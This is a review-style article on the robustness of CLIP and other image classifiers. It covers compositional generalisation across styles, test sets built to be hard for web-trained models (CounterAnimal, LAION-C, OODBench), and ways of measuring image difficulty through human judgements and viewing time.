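Adding other styles to the training data raises accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even when the data contains no sketches. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches, in turn, helped most with clipart. Under the texture rule, most clipart and sketches are renditions, so training on one and testing on the other would count as domain contamination. LAION-Natural is a harder test because it removes all of these related styles at once.

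More surprisingly, adding sketches of 330 classes to the training data doesn't help the model recognize sketches of the other 15. It gets 19.5% of the sketches of those 15 classes right when trained on photographs alone, and 19.2% when the other sketches are added.

### A misleading shortcut

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to associate sketches with particular classes. If every sketch in training shows one of 330 classes, the model can learn that a sketch always belongs to one of them. It is then biased towards those classes' names when it is given a sketch of something else, such as a lion.

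To test this, they replaced the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch of objects that aren't on DomainNet's list. The model still learns what sketches look like, but none of the classes it sees as sketches is a possible answer. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when photographs were the only other training data, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when the four other styles were included.

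ImageNet-Sketch differs from DomainNet's sketches in other ways, so the swap alone doesn't prove that the shortcut was the cause. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers kept all the ImageNet-Sketch drawings and gradually removed the DomainNet classes that were possible answers. With a couple of exceptions, accuracy on the test classes went up each time.

So CLIP can generalise to new pairings of class and style. Training on the best combination instead of photographs alone raises accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 36.9%, about 70% of the way to the 44.3% of the model that had seen sketches of the test classes. But this required choosing training sketches whose classes were not among the answers, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model without knowing the test in advance. Some of the harm may also come from the test's format. The bias affects how the model chooses between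 familiar and unfamiliar classes, so it would probably matter less if all the possible answers were unfamiliar.

Kempf and colleagues added images of the 15 classes in the test style a few per cent at a time. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of images added for every style except doodles. The models needed all of the available images to close the rest of the gap and reach the top score.

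### Other networks and datasets

Supervised classifiers trained on the same images follow the same pattern. Adding the four other styles raised their accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%, so varied styles help a network with or without language, as one would expect from Fang and colleagues' experiments. The classifiers were also vulnerable to the shortcut. When training included no images in the test style, they were more accurate than CLIP on four of the five styles, and CLIP was more accurate on sketches. When training included 330 classes in the test style, CLIP was more accurate on all four styles with complete results. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP's richer captions might explain this.

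Adding other styles also helped with two different image encoders and a different contrastive loss. It helped less when the photographs came from CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned web images. The CC12M model without added styles already classified 48.3% of the sketches correctly, and adding the other styles raised this to only 51.2%. CC12M itself contains many sketches and clipart images, so its "photographs only" model had already been trained on the test style.

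### Why doodles fail

The doodles show a clear failure of compositional generalisation. The model trained on all the other styles and on doodles from 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other 15. It learned to classify doodles without connecting them to what it had learned from photographs.

The captions seemed a possible cause because half of them named the style, which could lead the model to separate doodles from other images. Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with captions that never mentioned the style. The image vectors of doodles moved closer to those of other images of the same classes, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

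They then compared how the network processes different styles. For each class in each style, they found the neurons with the largest effect on the answer and the strongest connections leading to them, which together they called a *circuit*. They measured how much the circuits for the same class overlapped between styles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 on average for the other styles. The vectors inside the network were also less alike for doodles. They interpret this to mean that the network handles doodles separately, so what it learns about lions from photographs can't help it with a doodle of a lion. This is plausible, but the difference in circuits is modest and could be either a cause or a result of the failure.

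### Compositional generalisation in web data

Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation could also explain the small losses in the 2023 pruning experiment. In their view, the pruning removed sketches of the test classes but kept many sketches of other things, leaving a training set much like their own most successful one. The comparison is only approximate, because the pruning selected images by similarity rather than class. Some of the 12 million or more remaining renditions probably showed the test classes, so the model may not have needed to generalise compositionally.

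To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a version of LAION that keeps every drawing except those of ImageNet's classes. LAION-Rendition would be a good starting point because its images are already sorted by style, so they would only need to identify the objects in the images.

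## 2024 to 2026: test sets made to be hard for web-trained models

CLIP models had reached about 89% on ImageNet-R by 2022. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe recent models' scores on ImageNet-era tests as saturating.

ImageNet-R can still be used to compare models that score this high. It has 30,000 images, so the 95% margin of error at 89% is about 0.35 points, and a one-point difference between two models is unlikely to be chance. Scores also still vary widely among smaller models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports a range of 60.5% to 79.2% for OpenAI's CLIP ResNets. But if a model's training data included millions of renditions, its score doesn't show how well it classifies unfamiliar images.

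Several groups have therefore designed test sets to be hard for web-trained models. An image can be hard even when similar images are common in the training data, so each test set needs evidence that its images are rare there. The quality of that evidence varies a lot.

### Selecting images against a model

The simplest way to make a hard test is to keep the images that an existing model gets wrong. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which makes its scores hard to interpret even when the photographs are ordinary.

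Suppose models A and B each classify 750 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and both are right on 650. B is then right on 100 of the 250 photographs that A gets wrong. On a test made from A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. A test made from B's mistakes would reverse the scores. The models are equally accurate on the full set, and neither test has any images that are unusual for both.

This effect is strong on ImageNet-A. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 0.8% of the images right, while a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder gets 22.8%, despite being 16 points less accurate on ImageNet. A supervised vision transformer, ViT-B/16, gets 50.6%, slightly more than the 49.4% of the CLIP model with the same type of encoder. The accuracy trend on ImageNet-A bends near ResNet-50 for the same reason. The filter pushes accuracy towards zero for models that make similar mistakes to ResNet-50, and accuracy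 climbs steeply as models become better than ResNet-50 or just different from it.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to CLIP with a test set called CounterAnimal. The researchers collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They discarded unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the "hard" group. The test set covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

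For example, the CLIP model recognises 97.62% of ice bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. Its average accuracy over all 45 animals falls from 67.1% to 37.0%.

Other CLIP models also do worse on the hard photographs, though their accuracy usually drops less than that of the model used to select them. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has the same architecture as that model but different training data, and it still recognises 93.6% of the ice bears on grass. Its average drop is 23.5 points, compared with 30.2 for the selecting model. With OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead of the single one used for selection, the selecting model's drop shrinks to 23.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that their procedure mainly overfitted to the prompt.

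Supervised ImageNet models have smaller drops, such as 15.4 points for ResNet-50 and 10.0 for ViT-B/16. In four pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy on the easy photographs, from AlexNet at 59.6% to ConvNeXt-L at 89.1%, the ImageNet model is also 1.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than its CLIP counterpart on the hard photographs.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet models are more robust to the misleading backgrounds in CounterAnimal. That is accurate as long as the last two words stay in. To find out how much depended on the selection, they repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table compares the two models that did the selecting, along with OpenAI's best CLIP model and a supervised transformer of similar accuracy on the easy groups (accuracies in per cent):

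| Model | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | CounterAnimal-I, easy | CounterAnimal-I, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 57.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 81.4 | 66.1 | 80.7 | 53.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at high resolution, OpenAI | 86.4 | 73.1 | 84.1 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 66.6 |

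The supervised transformer scores 1.8 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP on the hard photographs chosen using a CLIP model, and 5.0 points lower on those chosen using an ImageNet model. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP and ImageNet models rely on different backgrounds, and that a test chosen to be hard for one kind of model favours the other. It doesn't show that CLIP is less robust to backgrounds in general.

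Most of the reversal comes from the ImageNet models. OpenAI's CLIP loses about 13 points on both tests, while the supervised transformer's loss rises from 10 points to 18. This is possibly because all the ImageNet models were trained on the same photographs, so a background that misleads one tends to mislead the rest. CLIP models trained on different web collections have less in common.

Unlike ImageNet-A, CounterAnimal comes with some direct evidence about the training data. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, for each animal and counted the backgrounds in the 100 most relevant pictures. For ice bears, they found 17 on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Arctic foxes were one exception, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass, the hard background. The counts are small and the backgrounds counted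 don't always match those in the test, but the results support the claim that the hard pairings are mostly less common on the web. Less common pairings may still appear many times in the training data, since one picture in 100 search results could correspond to a large number of pictures in a collection of billions.

### Where the reliance on backgrounds comes from

More training data of the same kind did little to reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M loses 20.9 points, and one trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large, loses 20.0. Larger encoders do better, and so do models trained on heavily filtered data. A ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B, a filtered set of about two billion image-text pairs, loses 14.4 points.

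Wang and colleagues argue, contrary to the theory of Xue and colleagues, that the contrastive loss offers no protection against relying on the background. In almost the same simplified setting of animals and backgrounds, they prove that CLIP gets at least about half of the pictures wrong when the two conflict, provided that the background almost always matches the class in training and has a strong enough signal. If the animal signal has mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average background signal must be at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$. The two results don't really contradict each other, because Xue and colleagues gave the animal and background signals equal average strength, and detailed captions then tipped the balance towards the animal. Wang and colleagues make the background signal stronger on average, and captions don't overcome that advantage.

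An experiment with coloured backgrounds supports this. In *ColoredCOCO*, each of nine kinds of object appears on its own background colour in most of the training pictures, and the test pairs the objects with other colours. OpenAI's ViT-B/16, used zero-shot, gets 73.1% right on familiar pairings and 71.2% on new ones. After fine-tuning with the contrastive loss, it gets 97.9% on familiar pairings but only 21.0% on new ones. Accuracy on new pairings was just 1.7% when the captions also named the background colour, even though this should have helped the model separate the colour from the object. An ordinary classifier trained on the same encoder scored a similar 1.3%.

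This result comes from fine-tuning on a small artificial dataset, so it is weak evidence about training from scratch on varied captions. It does show how quickly CLIP can learn a misleading cue from its training data.

### Natural shifts, altered images and attacks

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* brings many existing tests together in a benchmark called RoZ. It has three parts:

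- seven natural shifts: the five usual ones and two sets of video frames;
- three synthetic shifts: ImageNet-C's corruptions, ImageNet-P's sequences of small changes, and Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in other textures;
- eleven attacks, ten of which make small changes to the pixels, while the other writes the name of a wrong class on the picture.

CLIP models are above the ImageNet baseline on the natural shifts, as they were in OpenAI's tests. On the other two parts, they do an average of 11.8 points worse than the corresponding supervised models.

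CLIP's advantage on natural shifts looks much narrower in raw accuracy. The CLIP version of ViT-B/16 beats the supervised one by 26.9 points on ImageNet-R and 10.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, but by only 2.3 on ObjectNet. It is slightly or clearly behind on the other four natural tests. It has positive effective robustness on most of these tests only because its ImageNet accuracy is much lower, at 66.9% against 84.2%. Its two large leads are on the tests made of depictions, where domain contamination matters most.

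Lower starting accuracy also explains part of CLIP's deficit on the altered images, since RoZ matches models by architecture, not by accuracy. But it can't explain the results for written words. On ImageNet photographs with a wrong class name written in eight places, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.7%, while its CLIP counterpart's fell from 59.9% to 22.6%. The CLIP model gave the written name as its answer 40% of the time. CLIP has learned to read a little from captioned web images. Pictures with words on them are common on the web, so this weakness comes from the training data rather than from a lack of it.

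The pixel attacks show the effect of selection again. In four of the ten, called transfer attacks, the attacker doesn't have the target model and designs the changes to fool a substitute, here a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. One such attack lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 47.9% and its CLIP counterpart's to 52.3%, even though CLIP had started 16 points behind. When the attacks used the target's own responses to find harmful changes, the ordinary network did better, with 57.9% against CLIP's 30.5% in one case.

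The benchmark's makers suspect that CLIP does badly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacks such images. To look for overlap, they removed test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items that they treat as part of that data. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. This is weak evidence, because images that resemble others may simply be easier, and because YFCC100M covers only a fraction of CLIP's training data. For ImageNet-C, by contrast, Li and colleagues easily found similar pictures when they searched LAION for its kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. If CLIP struggles with blur even though blurred pictures are common on the web, a low score doesn't prove that the images are unfamiliar.

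### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues therefore looked for distortions that hardly occur on the web, even if they were highly artificial. Their test set, LAION-C, applies six distortions at five strengths to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, for 131,040 images in total.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | From the mildest to the strongest level |
|---|---|---|
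| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with squares, circles, stars and so on | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs over it | 100 to 1,200 patches |
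| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat, chair and snake, so chance is 6.25%. For a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 outputs, Li and colleagues average the probabilities of the classes within each category, so that a category with many classes gets no advantage. They tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the five strengths:

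| | ImageNet | LAION-C | Checkerboard | Shapes | Glitched | Lines | Stickers | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 89.8 | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 48.8 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3 | 57.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 22.4 | 52.6 |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP on LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| BEiT-v2 large | 87.4 | 47.7 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 63.2 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 52.4 |
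| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 | 46.4 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 19.2 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 34.9 |
| Best human | – | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 58.0 |
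| Average human | – | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 50.8 |

Training on web images gives a clear lead on ImageNet-R but not on LAION-C. The ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21K and the one trained on LAION have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet-21K model is 10.7 points ahead on LAION-C. The training data may not explain the whole gap, because the ImageNet-21K model also uses smaller image patches and the two had different training recipes. The CLIP models in the table had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which tends to reduce effective robustness, so these results don't show how zero-shot CLIP would do.

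The results for Stickers suggest that the training method can make a distortion familiar to a model even if the training images don't. EVA and BEiT-v2 were trained to predict hidden patches of images, which is quite similar to recognising a partly covered photograph. The four such models in the main results score between 34.6% and 53.4% on Stickers, while no other classifier scores above 24.6%. Li and colleagues mention this training method as a possible reason for the models' success with covered objects. It doesn't explain everything, since BEiT-v2 is close to chance on Geometric Shapes, which also hide parts of the picture.

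### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is the search that found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. They don't report a matching search for their own distortions, some of which closely resemble images found online. Photographic mosaics are popular, and glitch art is an established style. The code for the Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch art.

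Li and colleagues also use difficulty as a proxy for distance from the training data. Models do well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C, so they infer that LAION-C is probably further from that data. But they had chosen the distortions partly for being difficult. They dropped simpler distortions that models handled well in early tests, and they adjusted the strengths until either people or a ViT-B performed at chance on the strongest level. These choices partly guaranteed low scores, whether or not LAION contains similar images.

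The remaining check is the Fréchet distance (FID), which doesn't depend on accuracy. A CLIP encoder turns the images in each set into vectors. If these have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. But the formula compares whole collections, so a set made up only of sketches could also be far from LAION, even though LAION has millions of renditions. The distance shows that LAION-C isn't typical of the web, but not that the web has few such pictures.

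An experiment by Li and colleagues may be better evidence of whether LAION contained many similar pictures. To check that the distorted images could be recognised at all, they fine-tuned the ViT-H/14 on over 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. Its average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs stayed above 99%. Its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. If the model had already learned from many similar pictures, this matched training should have helped less. But the gain doesn't prove that LAION had none, because matched training also helps on ordinary photographs.

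### People and models on the same images

Nineteen students took part in the human experiment, in a darkened booth with a chin rest to keep their distance from the screen constant. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice images had different distortions, so that nobody could get used to the ones in the experiment. Each student classified 600 images, which gave 11,400 answers.

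EVA scored 67.5%, above the best human score of 55.2%. Li and colleagues describe a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people. The models' advantage is concentrated in three distortions. The best model leads the best human by 35 points on Luminance Checkerboard, 41 on Geometric Shapes and 18 on Stickers. It leads by 3 points on Vertical Lines, the two are almost equal on Glitched, and the best human leads by 4 points on Mosaic.

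"Best" also means something different for people and for models. Each student saw 600 images covering only two distortions, so about six people saw each distortion, and the 55.2% appears to combine the best scores of different people. The best model was picked from a much larger group. The models look even better against the average person, but people might also have done better with more time.

The models may not be recognising the objects in the way people do. At the strongest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use what remains of the background. They also checked whether models and people fail on the same images, using a measure called error consistency:

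$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If each is right half the time and $p_o = 0.65$, then $p_e = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.3$. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45, so the models' mistakes overlap only moderately with people's, and an image that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

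### When the training data are unknown

The training data of many current models are secret, so researchers cannot make even the rough checks that are possible with LAION. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by defining "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They count an object in an image as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or appears in an unusual form. Even an object from a common category, such as cars or people, can be OOD, because the definition depends on whether training has taught the model enough about objects in that situation.

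To find such objects, they took images from two sets of everyday scenes and two sets of street scenes for self-driving cars, and scored each object's label against its image with two models, CLIP and BLIP-2. A model flagged an object as OOD if its label scored below a threshold $T$ or if some wrong label scored higher than its own. Objects flagged by only one model went into a simple subset of about 22,000 items, and those flagged by both went into a hard subset of about 18,000. People then checked samples of the result.

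The justification comes from the contrastive loss. For an ideally trained model, the score of image $x$ with text $c$ is

$$f(x,c) = \tau \log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x)$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the text becomes once the image is known, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $b(x)$ depends only on the image. Lin and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model has learned the connection poorly, but an ideally trained model can also give a low score. People who caption a street photograph rarely mention the bicycle at the edge, so "bicycle" gets a low score even if the training data has millions of such photographs. An object can also fall below the threshold $T$ just because its image has a low $b(x)$. This term cancels out when labels are compared on the same image, but not when a score is compared with $T$, which is the same for all images.

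The tests use paired questions with opposite answers, such as whether an image contains a car and whether it does not, so always answering yes doesn't raise a model's score. Most of the ten models tested are 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard subset than on ordinary items, with GPT-4o at 26%. The models mostly fail by overlooking objects, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car.

Lin and colleagues support the OOD label with a statistical argument. They built a matching set from the training portions of their sources and looked for its image-text pairs in the training data of open models. They count the set as OOD for a model if the 95% upper limit on the share of pairs found is at most 5%. This held for 49 of 50 models, so they infer that it would hold for at least about 89% of comparable models. A further test found no meaningful difference between this set and the benchmark. The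 overlap count is useful evidence against sample contamination, but a model's training data could contain few of these pairs and still include many other street photographs with half-hidden bicycles.

For closed models, the only evidence is that their accuracy falls about as much as that of the open models. This again uses difficulty as a proxy, on items that two models had already found difficult. Some of the models tested may also be closely related to the models used for scoring, since the LLaVA family, for example, builds on CLIP's image encoder. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to work through the image step by step, accuracy on the hard subset rose by about 10% for Gemini and two versions of InternVL. This involved no new training, so at least some of the errors came from how the models used what they had already learned.

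## How the difficulty of a test image should be measured

LAION-C and OODBench both treat a low score as a sign that the images are unfamiliar to the model. But a model can also do badly on images that are hard because they are dark, cluttered or ambiguous. These two causes are easy to confuse on ImageNet-R, whose drawings are hard for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs but fairly easy for one trained on images from the web.

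### Two reasons for a low score

Imagine a test with 500 dim, cluttered photographs and 500 clean drawings. Model P trained only on photographs, and model W trained on web images that include many drawings. These are their accuracies, in per cent:

| | Hard photographs | Clean drawings | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 98 | 84 |
| Model P | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| Model W | 55 | 85 | 70 |
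| Model P, after training on drawings too | 65 | 83 | 74 |

W scores 20 points higher than P on the whole test, but 10 points lower on the photographs, which people find hard. Its lead comes entirely from the drawings, which people find easy but which were absent from P's training data. On a test with 900 of the photographs and 100 of the drawings, P would score 62% and W 58%. After training on drawings, P also scores higher than W on the original test.

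The last row suggests a way to split a drop in accuracy into two parts. Let $a_{\text{ref}}$ be a model's accuracy on ordinary images, $a$ its accuracy on the test images, and $a^{*}$ its accuracy on them after matched training, meaning training on images of the same kind. Then

$$a_{\text{ref}} - a = \underbrace{(a_{\text{ref}} - a^{*})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(a^{*} - a)}_{\text{unfamiliarity}}$$

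In the LAION-C fine-tuning experiment, the ViT-H/14 classified over 99% of undistorted photographs correctly and 57% of distorted ones. Fine-tuning it on matching distortions raised the 57% to 88%, so about 31 points of the 42-point drop came from unfamiliarity with the distortions and 11 from the difficulty of the images.

This split depends on the network and on how much matched training it gets, since a better network might also recover some of the 11 points. Measuring it requires many similar images and a new training run for every model. Researchers mostly use easier substitutes based on people's judgements, the behaviour of models, the contents of the training data or labels for what is unusual about an image.

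### How often annotators accept the label

An image's *selection frequency* is the share of annotators who agree that it shows a given class. Recht and colleagues used it to build ImageNet-V2. They collected about ten judgements per candidate photograph, then matched ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies within each class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of ImageNet-V2's ten goldfish photographs came from that range. This should have made the two test sets equally hard for people, so it was puzzling that models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2.

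Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in these judgements. If eight out of ten annotators accept a photograph, the true rate among all annotators could be 0.7 or 0.9. The lower rate is more likely for a candidate from a Flickr search, which returns many poor matches, than for a photograph from ImageNet, where 0.9 is more likely because ImageNet's makers had already filtered out the poor ones. Pairing the two photographs therefore puts a harder image into the new test set.

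Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins by their past flips. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads and every coin in another pile is fair. After ten flips each, a few of the fair coins will have landed heads every time, so they will match the rigged coins even though they are still fair.

A toy model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies $s$ follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution on Flickr and a $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which is shifted towards higher values, in ImageNet. With $n$ annotators per image, the matched set has the distribution

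$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and 10 annotators, 29% of the matched set is in effect a random draw from Flickr. The share falls to 9% with 40 annotators.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new judgements per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures rose, probably because the workers were screened more strictly, but ImageNet's is now the higher of the two. The original data also showed the bias, since the gap in model accuracy grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators instead of ten.

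They next estimated how models would do on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the photographs by the new judgements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the same noise remains in that estimate, because a frequency estimated from 40 judgements is not exact either. A statistical model that accounts for the noise put the remaining drop at 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so about 8 of the 11.7 points came from images that were also harder for people. The slope of the line relating ImageNet-V2 accuracy to ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01. Gains on ImageNet still carry over in full to ImageNet-V2, but they are no longer clearly larger there.

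Even the figure of 3.6 points may be too high. Some annotators accept more images than others regardless of what the images show, and the statistical model doesn't account for this. ImageNet's photographs have also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones have passed only one.

Selection frequency has weaknesses as a general measure of difficulty. Agreeing that a picture shows a throne is easier than picking "throne" from a list of 1,000 names. A low value can also mean that the label is wrong, and some of the ImageNet images that no annotator selected appear to be mislabelled. On ImageNet-R, selection frequency would probably vary little, because its makers kept only the renditions that workers selected and students then checked.

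### How accurate people are

Researchers can also give people the same task as the models. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) did this with all 1,000 classes. Five of the researchers trained for about two months on ImageNet photographs and wrote a guide to the classes. Each then labelled a mix of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2, at a median of 26 seconds per image. Because many photographs show several objects, an answer counted as correct if it matched any label that reviewers had accepted for the image.

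The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent. "Fast" images are those that the five people labelled in a median time of a minute or less. The FixRes network was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the AdvProp network's training included adversarial examples.

| | All, ImageNet | All, V2 | Objects only, ImageNet | Objects only, V2 | Fast, ImageNet | Fast, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
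| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 91.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 96.2 | 92.3 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

On ImageNet-V2, all five people scored within one point of their ImageNet accuracy, while the three models lost 5 to 9 points. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the shift between the two datasets poses no challenge to people and that robustness to small shifts is a real problem for neural networks.

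This seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found that the new photographs were harder for people, but the two studies gave people different tasks. Crowd workers looked through grids of 48 pictures, while the trained labellers had unlimited time and could compare each photograph with 100 examples of every class. A trained labeller may easily classify a photograph that a hurried worker fails to recognise. With 1,000 photographs per set, the labellers' scores also have margins of error of a point or more, so a small difference in difficulty could go unnoticed.

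Both groups seem to be partly right. The five people labelled 756 of the ImageNet photographs quickly but only 714 of the ImageNet-V2 ones, so the new set is a little harder by this measure. On the photographs labelled quickly, FixRes loses 3.9 points instead of 5.9, and AdvProp loses 3.6 instead of 5.3. Photographs that take people longer therefore account for part of the models' drop, but the models still do worse on the new set when the photographs are easy for people.

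Human accuracy also depends on what people have learned. All five people mislabelled the same ten of the 2,000 photographs, nine of which showed dogs and one a monkey. ImageNet's training set has hundreds of labelled photographs of every breed, far more than most people have seen. Like classifiers, people do badly on unfamiliar images, so their scores don't measure difficulty alone.

How long people may look at an image also matters. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noise and blur. In the 85,120 trials, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among 16 broad categories. The researchers showed a pattern after each image to limit further processing by the brain and make the comparison with simple feedforward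 networks fair.

The best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets. The largest gains came from more training data, in networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images. Geirhos and colleagues note that all 17 sets are tests for models trained on ImageNet. Sketches may be familiar to a model trained on 940 million web images, so its lead over people could again come partly from its training data. Models that beat people who see an image for a fifth of a second could also still do worse than people who get half a minute.

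### How long people need to look

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measure an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it to recognise the object. They showed each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for ten seconds, followed by a masking pattern, and asked people which of 50 household objects it contained. Seven people saw each image at each duration. The *minimum viewing time* is the shortest duration at which at least half of them chose the correct object. They collected 200,382 judgements of 4,771 images, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet.

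People found the two test sets about equally hard, but models do much worse on ObjectNet. The models' drop there therefore seems to come from unfamiliar photographs, whereas most of the drop on ImageNet-V2 seems to come from harder ones. The literature on robustness counts both ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 as natural distribution shifts.

Mayo and colleagues also found that, in most families of models, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet narrows as models get bigger on images that people recognise quickly, but hardly changes on those that need a long look. CLIP models were the exception and improved on both, for reasons the researchers call unknown. These results also show a limit of treating a drop in accuracy as the sum of one part due to difficulty and another due to unfamiliarity, because the same unfamiliarity lowers accuracy more when the image is already hard.

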